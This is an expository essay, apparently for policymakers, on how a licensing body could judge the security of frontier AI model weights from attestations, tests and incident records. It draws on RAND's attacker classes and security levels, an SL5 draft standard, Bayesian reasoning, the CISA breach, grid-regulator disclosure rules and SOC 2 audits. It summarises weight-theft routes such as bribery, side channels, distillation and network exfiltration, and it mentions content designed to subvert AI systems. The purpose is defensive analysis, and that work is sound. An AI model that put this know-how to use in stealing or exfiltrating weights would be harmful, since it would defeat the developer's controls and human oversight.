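# Judging the security of AI model weights from outcomes, without seeing the security architecture

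## What the reviewer has to decide, and how evidence should change the answer

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires during training, and they encode its core capabilities. In the largest language models they fill terabytes of storage. Producing them takes a lot of money, data and computing time. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running a model of that period cost far less, which RAND put at under half a cent of computing per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Besides the weights and computing power, a thief needs only the network's design, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights.

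Theft here means copying, so the developer still has its file and may not notice the theft. The thief can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring and can pass on further copies. The developer has no way to recall stolen weights. RAND counts one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, as irreversible, citing the leak of Meta's language model in 2023 and that of a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

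Governments could require a licence for frontier training runs, the very large computations that produce the most capable models, and make weight security a condition of the licence. No international body issues such licences. The closest experience comes from AI developers, domestic AI law, and the regulators of nuclear plants, power grids, chemical sites and banks.

The reviewer, meaning the person or body that decides on weight security, would be approving a forecast, because the weights do not exist yet when a developer applies. The defences will have to protect the weights while the developer trains the model, does research on it, uses it internally and sells access to it, and perhaps while customers run it on their own premises. RAND treats these as five separate environments to protect.

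The straightforward way to judge the defences is to read how the developer built them. But a document explaining them would also help a thief, so the developer may not want to share it. The reviewer might then have to rely on evidence of results, such as certificates, measurements, test reports and records of past incidents. Whether that evidence can be enough depends first on what "secure enough" means.

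### Five levels, five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI field, and compiled 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Many are ordinary, such as exploiting unpatched software, cracking passwords, or stealing a less secure second copy of the data. Others are closer to espionage, such as reading a computer's stray electromagnetic emissions, bribing or extorting staff, or placing an agent among the job candidates. The most extreme are armed break-in and military takeover. A few apply only to AI systems, such as distillation, in which the attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers.

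RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and then listed the attacks. Next, it drew on the experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack is for each class. The five security levels are based on these classes.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Who that includes | Some measures on RAND's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | Hobbyists; wholly untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
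| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a low-priority attempt | Weights only on servers, never on local devices; external security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy; two independent security layers |
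| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, able to run over 100 such operations a year | Hardware limits on the rate of output; four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that those states prioritise | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

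Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Eight of the 38 attacks were rated infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has worried only about criminals may not have considered these attacks.

The definition of SL5 is also weaker than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations in question. In a 2024 study, RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach. Nevo, the study's lead author, has since written in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against such operations.

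### An outcome in the definition, controls in the checklist

Each of the five definitions describes an outcome in which a certain attacker fails. Nobody can inspect a future outcome, so RAND gave each level a benchmark, a list of measures that it estimates to be the minimum for a system at that level. RAND generally put each measure in the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it guards against, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

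A developer can implement everything on the SL3 list and still not meet the definition of SL3. It may, for example, have left a copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, where a criminal group can take it. RAND warns that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and suggests using them to spot organisations that fall consistently short of what experts expect. The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder OC5. The checklist is therefore least reliable as a guide to outcomes at the levels a licensing body would care about most.

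*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, is a recent attempt to write the top level down as a standard, and it has the same structure. It defines SL5 as security that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. The attacker it describes has the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It then lists SL5 requirements, which it adds to selected entries in NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

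The entry on exfiltration (moving data out of a system without permission) is about as close to an outcome as a control can be. The developer keeps the weights in an isolated enclave and fits hardware that caps how fast data can leave it. If the weights are large and the cap is low, copying them out over the network takes so long that the theft fails even when nobody detects it. For example, using invented figures, 2 terabytes of weights behind a cap of 1 megabit per second would take about 185 days to copy out over the network, which would stop an attacker who had three months but might not stop one who had years. Thiergart and colleagues also require exfiltration tests, but they let the developer decide how often to run them, and they list the right bandwidth threshold among their open questions.

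Another entry requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for content designed to subvert AI systems, yet Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. A developer could therefore meet this requirement in full and still be vulnerable to the attack it addresses. The draft also covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves the rest to later versions.

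If compliance with a list is only indirect evidence that the attacker will fail, a reviewer may reasonably wonder whether to ask for the list and the design behind it. Evidence of how the defences perform seems more direct, but it leaves some things out, and these are easiest to see by comparing it with the file it would replace.

### The architecture file and the evidence that might replace it

One control in the NIST catalogue, which Thiergart and colleagues carry over, specifies what a security architecture document must contain. The document must describe the required security functions accurately and completely, state which physical or logical component performs each one, and explain how the functions work together. For a frontier developer, it would contain network diagrams, configuration settings, lists of the people and programs that can access the weights, and probably a record of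 known, unrepaired gaps.

A competent reader with such a file can reason about attacks that nobody has tried yet. For example, RAND calls for four independent layers of security at SL4, and the reader could use the diagrams and access lists to check whether two supposedly independent layers depend on the same administrator's account. The reader might also find the second copy on the weaker server.

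Outcome evidence comes in four kinds, none of which directly supports that sort of reasoning. An attestation is a signed statement, by the developer or by an assessor who has examined the developer, that the defences meet stated criteria. A control-effectiveness metric, such as the share of test intrusions that the developer's staff detect, measures how well one protective measure works. In a penetration test, authorised testers try to break in within an agreed scope and time. An adversary exercise is a longer version that imitates a particular class of attacker and also tests the response. An incident history is a record of what has gone wrong. In each case the reviewer learns a verdict or a result and has to take on trust most of what it is based on.

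The two overlap. A test report that traces every step of a successful break-in also reveals part of the defences, and the bandwidth cap described above is both a performance figure and a configuration setting. From SL3 upwards, RAND's benchmarks call for elite outside testers with access to design and code. But at SL4 they also call for the developer to designate the sensitive details of its weight security system, presumably to restrict who sees them.

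### Naming the attacker, the asset and the period

The reviewer needs to judge a specific claim of roughly this form: the developer will prevent attackers up to class OC4 from obtaining this model's weights, including copies saved during training, from the first day of training until the end of 2028. "The developer's security is adequate" is too vague for any evidence to support or count against it.

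The attacker has to be a stated class because general phrases are too loose to check. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, gives the example of "a sufficiently motivated attacker", a condition so vague that nobody can convincingly show it was met. RAND's classes are rough, but once a class is named, people can at least argue about whether a given team of testers imitated it fairly.

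The reviewer has to specify the asset with the same care. RAND's 2024 study covers only theft, copying or mimicry of weights. Thiergart and colleagues also cover research software and the model's inputs and outputs, and they aim to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft. A separate RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, covers the know-how behind AI systems. Code and documents contain some of that know-how, but people also carry it in memory, and an insider can give some of it away in a brief conversation. A developer could protect its weights well but not its know-how, and the reviewer could not tell from a certificate for "AI security" in general which of them the assessor had examined.

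RAND's level definitions do not include a time period, so the reviewer has to add one. The feasibility scores refer to a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success is higher where many attempts are likely. If, hypothetically, each operation against a developer had a 5% chance of ending in theft, and ten independent operations took place before the licence ran out, the chance of at least one theft would be about 40%. Defences that are acceptable for a short licence could therefore be unacceptable for a long one.

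### How far a piece of evidence should move belief

A reviewer who begins with some degree of belief in the claim should revise it according to how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. This quantity is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem supplies the rule for using it:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 1 correspond to a probability of 50%, odds of 3 to 1 to a probability of 75%, and so on.

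As an invented example, suppose that 95% of developers with adequate security obtain a certain certificate, and that 70% of developers with inadequate security also obtain it. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 70, or about 1.36. A reviewer who initially thought adequate and inadequate security equally likely would move from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 1.36 to 1, or about a 58% probability that security is adequate. The certificate is weak evidence because most developers with inadequate security also obtain it. Failure to obtain it would be stronger evidence, since this happens to 5% of adequate developers and 30% of inadequate ones. The likelihood ratio would then be one sixth, and the probability of adequate security would fall from 50% to about 14%.

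If a second certificate arrives from a different auditor and the reviewer multiplies the odds by 1.36 again, belief rises to about 65%. But if the second auditor relied on the same assertions by the developer as the first did, any developer that obtained the first certificate would also obtain the second, whether or not its security was adequate. The ratio for the second certificate, given the first, is then exactly 1, and belief should stay at 58%. Real overlaps will mostly be partial, so the reviewer has to ask how much more probable each new item is if security is adequate than if it is inadequate, given the evidence already counted. Even if every certificate were fully independent of the others, it would take ten to move this reviewer from 50% to 95%.

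The result also depends on the reviewer's prior. For a claim of SL5, a prior of 50% would be far too high, given RAND's judgement and Nevo's. With a prior of 5%, the same certificate raises the probability that the claim is true to just under 7%.

The probability required for approval depends on how bad a wrong approval would be compared with a wrong refusal. If a wrong approval is nine times as bad, the reviewer should approve only above 90%, because the expected losses from approving and refusing are equal at that point. Nobody can reverse a theft, which is a reason to set the threshold high, but the exact number also depends on how much society loses when a sound project waits.

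Figures like the 95% and the 70% would be hard to obtain for any real certificate. Measuring the 95% would require a group of developers known to be adequate, and measuring the 70% would require a group known to be inadequate. The adequate group would be harder to identify, for reasons Herley sets out.

### What observation can show about security

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, divides systems into those that will avoid bad outcomes and those that will not. A successful attack shows that a system belongs to the second group, but no observation can show that it belongs to the first, because a system can also go years without an incident when it has a flaw that nobody has found or bothered to use. He says he has used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record does not prove the password is secure, but it does not support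 the advice against such passwords either.

Herley uses this asymmetry to distinguish two sorts of claim. The claim that a set of measures is sufficient can be refuted by one theft from a developer that had all of them. Refuting the claim that a measure is necessary would require identifying a secure system without it, and nobody can identify a secure system. New attacks can therefore justify adding measures to a list, but no experience can justify removing one. RAND's benchmarks are estimates of the minimum, so they include claims of necessity that cannot be refuted. A reviewer who rejected a developer for lacking a single item would be relying on expert judgement that later events could never correct.

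Replacing "secure" with a set of goals that an auditor can check makes compliance observable, but it doesn't guarantee security. Herley points out that an attacker who steps outside the model behind the goals still succeeds, and that nobody wanted the goals for their own sake.

Setting a time limit removes part of the difficulty. Herley's first result is that nobody can falsify a prediction that something will happen unless it has a time limit. With one, a period without theft would falsify a prediction that the weights will be stolen. This is of limited help in a licensing decision, because the reviewer has to decide before the period is over. Herley also assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, which is doubtful for weights. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed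 added that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The reviewer also cannot rely on comparing large groups, because there are few frontier developers and top-priority state operations are rare. Even with millions of users to observe, Herley estimates that showing a countermeasure helps would likely take several years if the attack strikes one user in a million each year.

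A reviewer can still learn a lot from outcomes. If testers with the means of an OC3 attacker steal a dummy file that stands in for the weights, the reviewer has firm grounds for refusal, because the claim to SL3 was false on that day. The developer may repair the flaw and apply again. Approval can only be based on probability, and passing a trial supports it only if an inadequate developer would probably have failed. A trial by a team with the skills of a good criminal group may well separate developers at SL3 from those below it. The same trial is almost no evidence for a claim of SL5, since a developer whose weights a top-priority state operation could steal would often pass it too, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

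## What security detail is worth to an attacker

A file describing a developer's security architecture would help someone steal model weights. Most of the evidence that might replace it would also help, though usually less. How much a document helps depends on how much work it saves the thief, who has to choose a developer, find a route to the weights, and carry out the theft before anyone interrupts it. Few companies train frontier models and they are well known, so a thief needs little help choosing one, except perhaps in learning which has the weakest security. Finding a route takes longer, because the thief must discover where the weights are, which machines and people can reach them, and which of those are vulnerable. Carrying out the theft requires a working method of entry and some idea of what will set off an alarm.

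### Ranking documents by the step they save

The table orders some typical documents on this basis, from the least exposing to the most.

| Document | What a thief would learn from it | Step it mainly saves |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict, such as "approved at SL3 until 2028" | Roughly how strong the developer is compared with others | Choosing a target |
| Certificate with a statement of scope | Which sites and systems an assessor examined, and by implication which ones nobody examined | Choosing a target, and a little of finding a route |
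| Control-effectiveness metrics | How often and how quickly staff detect an intruder | Choosing a target, and timing the theft |
| Summary of a penetration test or a past incident | The type of weakness that let someone in | Finding a route |
| Network diagram with access lists | Where the weights are, what protects them, and whom to bribe or impersonate | Finding a route |
| Network diagram with open findings | A way in that probably still works | Finding a route and carrying out the theft |

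The order is only a rule of thumb. A refusal helps a thief more than an approval does, because it shows that a competent reviewer found the defences too weak. Metrics help a thief more as they become more precise. If a developer reports that its staff take nine days on average to notice an intruder, a thief knows to finish within a week. Details also go out of date at different rates. Open findings are the most useful item in the table to a thief, but they lose most of their value once the developer repairs the flaws, whereas a network diagram may stay roughly accurate for years.

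The value of a document also depends on who obtains it. An amateur, the lowest of RAND's attacker classes, could do little with a network diagram. A leading intelligence agency could work out much of the diagram for itself, given time, but it would still gain from having the file because exploring the network risks setting off alarms.

An attacker can learn more from several documents together than from each one alone. Suppose a reviewer publishes a dated test summary that describes a weakness but omits the developer's name, and separately publishes the dates on which it tested each developer. A reader who matches the dates learns which developer has the weakness. Omitting the name would protect very little anyway, because there are so few frontier developers. The reviewer therefore has to consider everything an attacker could combine, including what is already public.

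*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) scores access in this way. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the paper with support from Google, and it draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access that an outside evaluator might have to a closed AI model could contribute to each type of harm. A high rating means that the access is a primary mechanism of the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means that the access meaningfully helps the attack but is not its main mechanism, and a low rating means that its contribution is indirect or limited.

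Read access to a model's internals, for example, has a high rating for model theft because it can include the weights. Access to the computing infrastructure has a medium rating for theft because of side-channel attacks, which recover data from by-products of computation such as timing or power use. Evaluation results have no rating for theft, but they have a medium rating for bypassing the model's safeguards because they reveal known vulnerabilities and defences. A penetration-test report is sensitive for a similar reason.

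The rating definitions would suit security documents well because they are based on how much harder an attack would be without the access. The ratings themselves do not transfer, because they cover access to models by evaluation companies and independent researchers, and Hurel and colleagues explicitly leave out regulators. Security architecture has no row of its own in the matrix and appears only as one of the documents that accompany the fullest level of access. Hurel and colleagues also describe the ratings as indicative. A reviewer cannot use a three-point scale to determine whether ten low-rated documents are worse than one high-rated document, or how likely any of them is to leak.

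### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

Many computer security experts would object that good defences should not depend on secrecy. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Modern ciphers meet this standard. The design of AES, which protects much of the world's stored data, is public, and cryptographers have been trying to break it for more than two decades. If someone steals a key, the owner can re-encrypt the data with a new one, and the cipher is as strong as before.

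The principle is harder to follow for an organisation's defences than for a cipher. A cipher's key is one short, random secret, while an organisation has many secrets, such as which administrator can reach the weights or which server has missed its updates, and changing them all could take months. A cipher also has the same design wherever people use it, so thousands of experts have a reason to study it and every user benefits from what they find. Only one company uses a given developer's network, so publishing its design would attract less useful criticism and help fewer defenders. A large organisation also nearly always knows of some flaws it has not yet repaired, whereas nobody would knowingly adopt a cipher with unrepaired flaws.

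In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton administration, examines how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalises. He classifies disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Open source software is his model for disclosures that help defenders a lot and attackers little, and military secrets are his model for the reverse. When a disclosure would help both a lot, as a warning about a newly discovered flaw might, the aim is to share it with defenders while keeping it from attackers. He places disclosures that help neither much in what he calls the public domain.

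Much of the difference between the open source and military cases comes from how often attackers can try. Swire's earlier draft on the same theme, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but anyone who escapes it or sees someone fall in will walk round it next time and can tell others where it is. The defender can recover some of the advantage by digging several pits or moving them between attacks. Swire contrasts the pit with a high wall, which works even though attackers can see it from far away, and with a hidden camera, which can stay secret through many attacks because intruders may never learn that it recorded them.

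An architecture file contains all three sorts of defence. A hardware cap on outbound data is like the wall, because knowing the limit helps a thief plan but doesn't let them exceed it. A decoy file that sets off an alarm when opened is like the pit. The rules that staff use to detect suspicious behaviour are like the camera, and they may be the most damaging part to leak, because repeated attacks would not necessarily reveal them. A reviewer could therefore ask for details of the physical limits with less concern than for details of the monitoring. Secrecy adds little protection to a developer's public login pages, which anyone can probe repeatedly with little effort. It adds more to an isolated network, where each attempt takes substantial resources and risks discovery.

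According to a synopsis on the Cybersecurity Wiki, Swire concludes that disclosure tends to help attackers and not defenders when the defenders can reliably identify one another and a hierarchy can put better defences in place. Disclosure is more useful to defenders when there are many outside users, no way to inform only the friendly ones, and nobody who can order improvements. A licensing regime would be much closer to the first case, which is the military one, because the reviewer is known and can demand repairs. The developer could therefore get much of the benefit of outside criticism by showing the file only to the reviewer.

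But Swire's 2001 draft also argues that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more about their systems than is good for society, and that government agencies have strong incentives to do the same because they face no market test. So when a developer claims that a document is too sensitive for the reviewer, the reviewer should ask which step of an attack the document would let an attacker skip. Outsiders could reasonably ask the same when a reviewer refuses to publish its decisions.

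### The break-in at CISA

If the developer shows the file to a reviewer, the file is only as safe as the reviewer's systems. For example, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) collected security information from chemical facilities through its Chemical Security Assessment Tool, as part of a federal anti-terrorism programme. An intruder broke into part of that system in January 2024.

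CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* describes three types of facility file that the system held. A Top-Screen survey gave a facility's name and address, the quantities and properties of its dangerous chemicals, and how it stored them. High-risk facilities also submitted a Security Vulnerability Assessment, which covered their critical assets, the location of their physical and cyber security features, and potential vulnerabilities. They then submitted a Site Security Plan or an equivalent, which explained how they had dealt with those vulnerabilities and could include their types of barrier, alarm and cybersecurity control. A Top-Screen survey would help an attacker choose a facility, and the other two files would help them find a way in. The system also held users' contact details and personal data about people the government had checked for links to terrorism,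 in some cases including passport numbers.

The intruder entered through an Ivanti Connect Secure appliance, a device that gives people remote access to an internal network. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* attributes the attack to a vulnerability in Ivanti's products, and notes that CISA had been warning other organisations since 2020 about state-backed hackers exploiting such vulnerabilities. The intruder installed a webshell, a program for remotely running commands and writing files on the device, and used it several times over two days. On 26 January CISA noticed suspicious activity, took the system offline and began a forensic investigation.

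In a letter to the facilities dated 20 June, nearly five months later, CISA (2024) reported that investigators had found no evidence that the intruder got beyond the Ivanti device, removed any data, or stole passwords or other credentials. CISA still warned every affected participant that someone could have accessed their files. The number of people and organisations potentially at risk met the legal threshold for a major incident. According to The Record, CISA did not respond when asked who was behind the attack.

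Encryption is one of the main reasons to think the damage was limited. CISA had encrypted all the information in the system with 256-bit AES, and it says the keys were hidden from the type of access the intruder had. An intruder who copied the files without the keys could not have read them. The design of AES is public, so this protection depended only on the keys, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. But a reviewer has to decrypt a file to read it, and an intruder on the reviewer's computer at that moment would not need the key.

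The reassuring findings come from CISA's investigation of its own system, and that investigation may have missed something. The case shows that an intruder can reach the edge of a government system full of security plans, even when a cybersecurity agency runs it. It doesn't show how often this happens. It also illustrates the risk of keeping files for a long time. CISA sent its letter to companies that might have submitted information as far back as June 2007, so some of the files at risk may have been more than sixteen years old.

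### What the US grid regulators decided to publish

A reviewer also has to decide how much to tell the public. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops and enforces security standards for the power grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees that work in the United States. When NERC fines a company for breaking a cybersecurity standard, it sends FERC a notice of penalty that describes the violation, the repairs and any vulnerabilities. From 2010, NERC also filed a public version of each notice. The public versions contained much of this detail but, with one exception, left out the company's name.

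In 2018 FERC received its first Freedom of Information Act request for one of the names, and many more followed. For each request, FERC's staff considered whether the name, combined with the details already published, would help someone plan an attack. They released only a few names. Their example of a violation that would be safe to attribute was a breach of a retired administrative rule about keeping detailed enough logs.

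In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed reversing the arrangement in a white paper that accompanied FERC's *Notice of White Paper* (2019). The public would see the company's name, the standard it had broken and the size of the penalty. All the technical detail would be confidential, and NERC would submit the notice only after the company had fixed the problem. The staffs accepted that naming a company might attract more scanning of its systems and more phishing, but they did not think the three facts would reveal enough for a focused attack. They were more worried about the existing notices, which described the weakness but withheld the name. A reader could learn the name from an employee or contractor, or deduce it from details that seemed insignificant, and would then know both.

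The Department of Energy (2019) generally supported the proposal. But after receiving 77 sets of comments, the two staffs changed their minds in 2020 and decided to withhold everything. They concluded that the security risk of disclosure outweighed the benefits of transparency, as S&P Global (2020) reported, and that even the name, standard and penalty could guide an attacker. An attacker might use the name to pick a target, the standard to guess what sort of weakness to look for, and the size of the penalty to guess how serious the weakness was. The company would have repaired that flaw, but the attacker might guess that it had similar ones. FERC had warned in a 2006 order that identifying a company with a vulnerable system would let attackers concentrate on it.

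Supporters of transparency argue that secrecy also protects poor regulation. The Foundation for Resilient Societies' *Comments submitted to FERC* (2019) complain that FERC had already had fourteen years to establish strong standards and tough enforcement, and warn of catastrophic blackouts unless it changed. If outsiders cannot see who broke the rules or what the penalty was, they cannot easily judge whether the regulator is doing its job, and companies have less to fear from being caught. There is some evidence for this argument. NERC first asked FERC to keep a violator's name confidential in 2010, but FERC's staff did not assess any such request until 2018, and the names stayed secret by default in the meantime.

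The security argument for withholding violators' names is probably weaker for frontier AI than for the grid. Publishing names could save an attacker a lot of searching among the many US electricity companies, but only a handful of developers have frontier weights. The argument for withholding the type of failure applies to both industries, because knowing it could help an attacker find a way in. A licensing body could perhaps publish its verdicts and keep the reasons confidential, which is close to what the staffs proposed in 2019.

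The dispute was only about publication. FERC and NERC both kept their own access to the details of violations. The 2020 decision is therefore a precedent for telling the public very little, but it does not support a developer who wants to withhold its architecture from the reviewer.

### The cost of each copy

An international licensing body might have several member states, each of which wants to read the architecture file for itself. A simple calculation, with invented figures, gives an idea of what this would cost. Suppose that the risk of theft over a year is 5% if the file stays secret and 15% if it leaks at the start of the year, and that each state has a 2% chance of leaking its copy. Then:

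added risk of theft = chance that at least one copy leaks × (risk after a leak − risk without one)

With one copy, the added risk is 2% of 10 percentage points, or 0.2 points. With ten copies that leak independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and the added risk is about 1.8 points. The total risk of theft would rise from 5% to about 6.8%.

The reviewer has to weigh this added risk against what the reading achieves. Suppose one reader finds flaws whose repair lowers the risk of theft by one percentage point, whether or not the file leaks, and further readers find nothing new. One copy is then clearly worthwhile, and with five copies the benefit still slightly exceeds the added risk. With six, the added risk is about 1.1 points, so the review makes theft more likely overall.

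The result depends on the states being equally careful and leaking independently of each other. A single state with a 20% chance of leaking the file would add 2 points on its own, more than the ten careful states combined. If all ten states read the file on one shared system, and it could leak only from that system, with a 2% chance, the added risk would fall back to 0.2 points. Letting reviewers read the file without keeping a copy would reduce the chance of a leak further.

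Publishing a verdict without the security details adds much less risk. If it raised the risk of theft from 5% to 5.1%, the increase would be 0.1 percentage points, even though every attacker could read the verdict. That is half the increase from giving the architecture file to one careful state.

A reviewer would find the jump from 5% to 15% the hardest figure to estimate, and it depends on the developer's defences. If a developer relies mainly on physical limits that hold even when attackers know about them, a leak might raise the risk by only one or two percentage points, and ten copies would add less than half a point. So a developer who insists that a leak would be disastrous also gives the reviewer some evidence that its security depends heavily on secrecy.

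## Attestations and certificates

A reviewer who does not want to hold a developer's architecture file could ask for an attestation instead. Companies already buy many attestations to reassure their customers. In the United States the usual one is a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, in which an accountancy firm gives its opinion on a company's security. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria and the rules that auditors must follow. Companies elsewhere more often seek a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

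### How a company gets a SOC 2 report

Before the auditor starts work, the company has already settled much of what the audit will find out. It chooses and pays the auditor, and it decides which systems the audit covers. The audit must use the AICPA's security criteria, but the company decides whether to add those for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The criteria are broad and refer to the company's own objectives. The company lists the controls it says meet them, such as closing an employee's account within a day of their departure.

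The company's managers write a description of the system and sign an assertion that it is accurate. The auditor decides how to test each control, but most of the evidence comes from the company, in the form of logs, screenshots, policies and interviews. If a control operates many times, the auditor usually tests a sample, which is likely to catch frequent failures but miss rare ones. If a company leaves 5% of departed employees' accounts open, a random sample of 25 departed employees will include at least one open account about 72% of the time. If it leaves only one account in 500 open, a sample of the same size will miss it 95% of the time, even though a thief may need only one account.

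The report contains the auditor's opinion, the managers' assertion, the system description, and a list of controls with the auditor's tests and results. The company can add comments at the end, for example to explain why a control failed. A report can contain several failed tests, which auditors call exceptions, and still have a favourable opinion if the auditor thinks the company met the criteria overall.

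Companies usually show a full SOC 2 report only to customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement. The SOC 3 report, which is for general readers, includes the auditor's opinion, management's assertion and a short description of the system's boundaries, but omits the tests and their results. Its readers therefore learn that the auditor was satisfied, but not which tests, if any, the company failed.

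### What each kind of attestation covers

| Attestation | Who signs it | Time it covers | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own statement | The developer | Whatever the developer chooses | Whatever the developer chooses |
| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification body | Three years, with a check each year | The scope, usually in a sentence or two |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | An accountancy firm | A single date | The system, its controls, and an opinion on their design |
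| SOC 2 Type 2 | An accountancy firm | A period, usually of three to twelve months | The same, plus an opinion on whether the controls worked, with each test and its result |
| SOC 3 | An accountancy firm | Usually the same period as a Type 2 report | The opinion and a short description |

A developer could pass a Type 1 audit the day after installing its controls, because the auditor only considers whether the controls are suitable and in place. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks that the controls operated throughout the period the report covers. A Type 2 report is therefore much better evidence about a training run, which may last for months.

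For ISO 27001, the certification body checks the company's management system, meaning the procedures by which it assesses risks, selects controls and corrects mistakes. The standard lists 93 reference controls, and the company must justify leaving any out. Its justifications are in the Statement of Applicability, which a reviewer should request along with the certificate. A company that has knowingly accepted a serious risk to its weights might still meet the standard.

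Attestations also differ in how sure the auditor has to be. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence to be highly confident, though not certain, in a positive opinion, for example that the controls were effective in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest that the company had failed the criteria. Doing less work makes the auditor more likely to miss a failure, so limited assurance has a likelihood ratio closer to 1. SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports both give reasonable assurance.

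However, the auditor is confident only that the developer meets the criteria, and neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 specifies an attacker. A licensing body could write its own criteria, perhaps based on RAND's list for SL3, and ask auditors for reasonable assurance that the developer meets them. The audit opinion would then at least concern weight theft, although a developer can meet every criterion and still fail to stop the attacker.

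### What to ask about a summary

*The Delve Scandal*, a Mondaq article for companies that rely on SOC 2 reports, recommends asking, among other things, what the audit covered, when the testing took place, what has changed since, and how independent the auditor was. A reviewer of weight security needs more specific versions of these questions.

The most important question is whether the audit covered every place that holds the weights. A developer could have an excellent SOC 2 report on its handling of customers' data from an auditor who never looked at the computer clusters where it trains its models. The reviewer should ask whether the audit covered those clusters, the storage for copies saved during training, researchers' copies, the servers that answer customers, and any copies on customers' premises. Auditors can also exclude a company's suppliers. If a developer trains on rented computers,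 the guards and locks may be covered only in the cloud provider's report, so the reviewer would need that report as well.

The reviewer should also compare the audit period with the life of the system. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure of one major model release roughly every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit would span about three releases. A developer applying for a licence may also plan to train on a cluster that did not exist during its last audit.

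An answer of "no exceptions" may cover controls that the auditor could not test. For example, if no security incident takes place during the audit, auditors cannot see how a company's staff respond to one, so they may record no exceptions and note separately that they could not test the control. A summary may omit that note. The reviewer should therefore ask which of the controls protecting the weights the auditor tested, which failed, and whether anyone retested the repairs.

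Lastly, the reviewer should ask who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether the fee depended on the result. There is good evidence that this matters from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied with the limits, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed, but a licensing body could adopt all of them.

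### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American startup whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. Investors valued it at about $300 million in 2025. In December of that year, hundreds of its clients received an email saying that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential draft reports was open to the public. In March 2026, an anonymous author who claims to work for a former client published a long accusation based on those drafts.

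DeepDelver (2026) alleges in *Delve* that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the audit firms signed them without real checks. DeepDelver also alleges that clients could accept ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. DeepDelver searched the 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak for typical sentences. One sentence about scanning devices for malware appeared in 493 of them, and another with a grammatical mistake appeared in 492.

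Some press accounts overstated this. Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026), for instance, reported that 99.8% of the reports had identical text apart from the name, logo and signature, but the 99.8% refers to individual sentences. Shared sentences show that the reports came from a template, which is common in auditing and is not fraud.

The test results are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports in the leak gave the same reason for not testing certain controls: there had been no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff, and no departing customers. If each company independently had only a 5% chance of a significant change in key staff during its audit, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be about 2 in a million. DeepDelver also found drafts in which the auditor's verdict was complete before the client had described its system.

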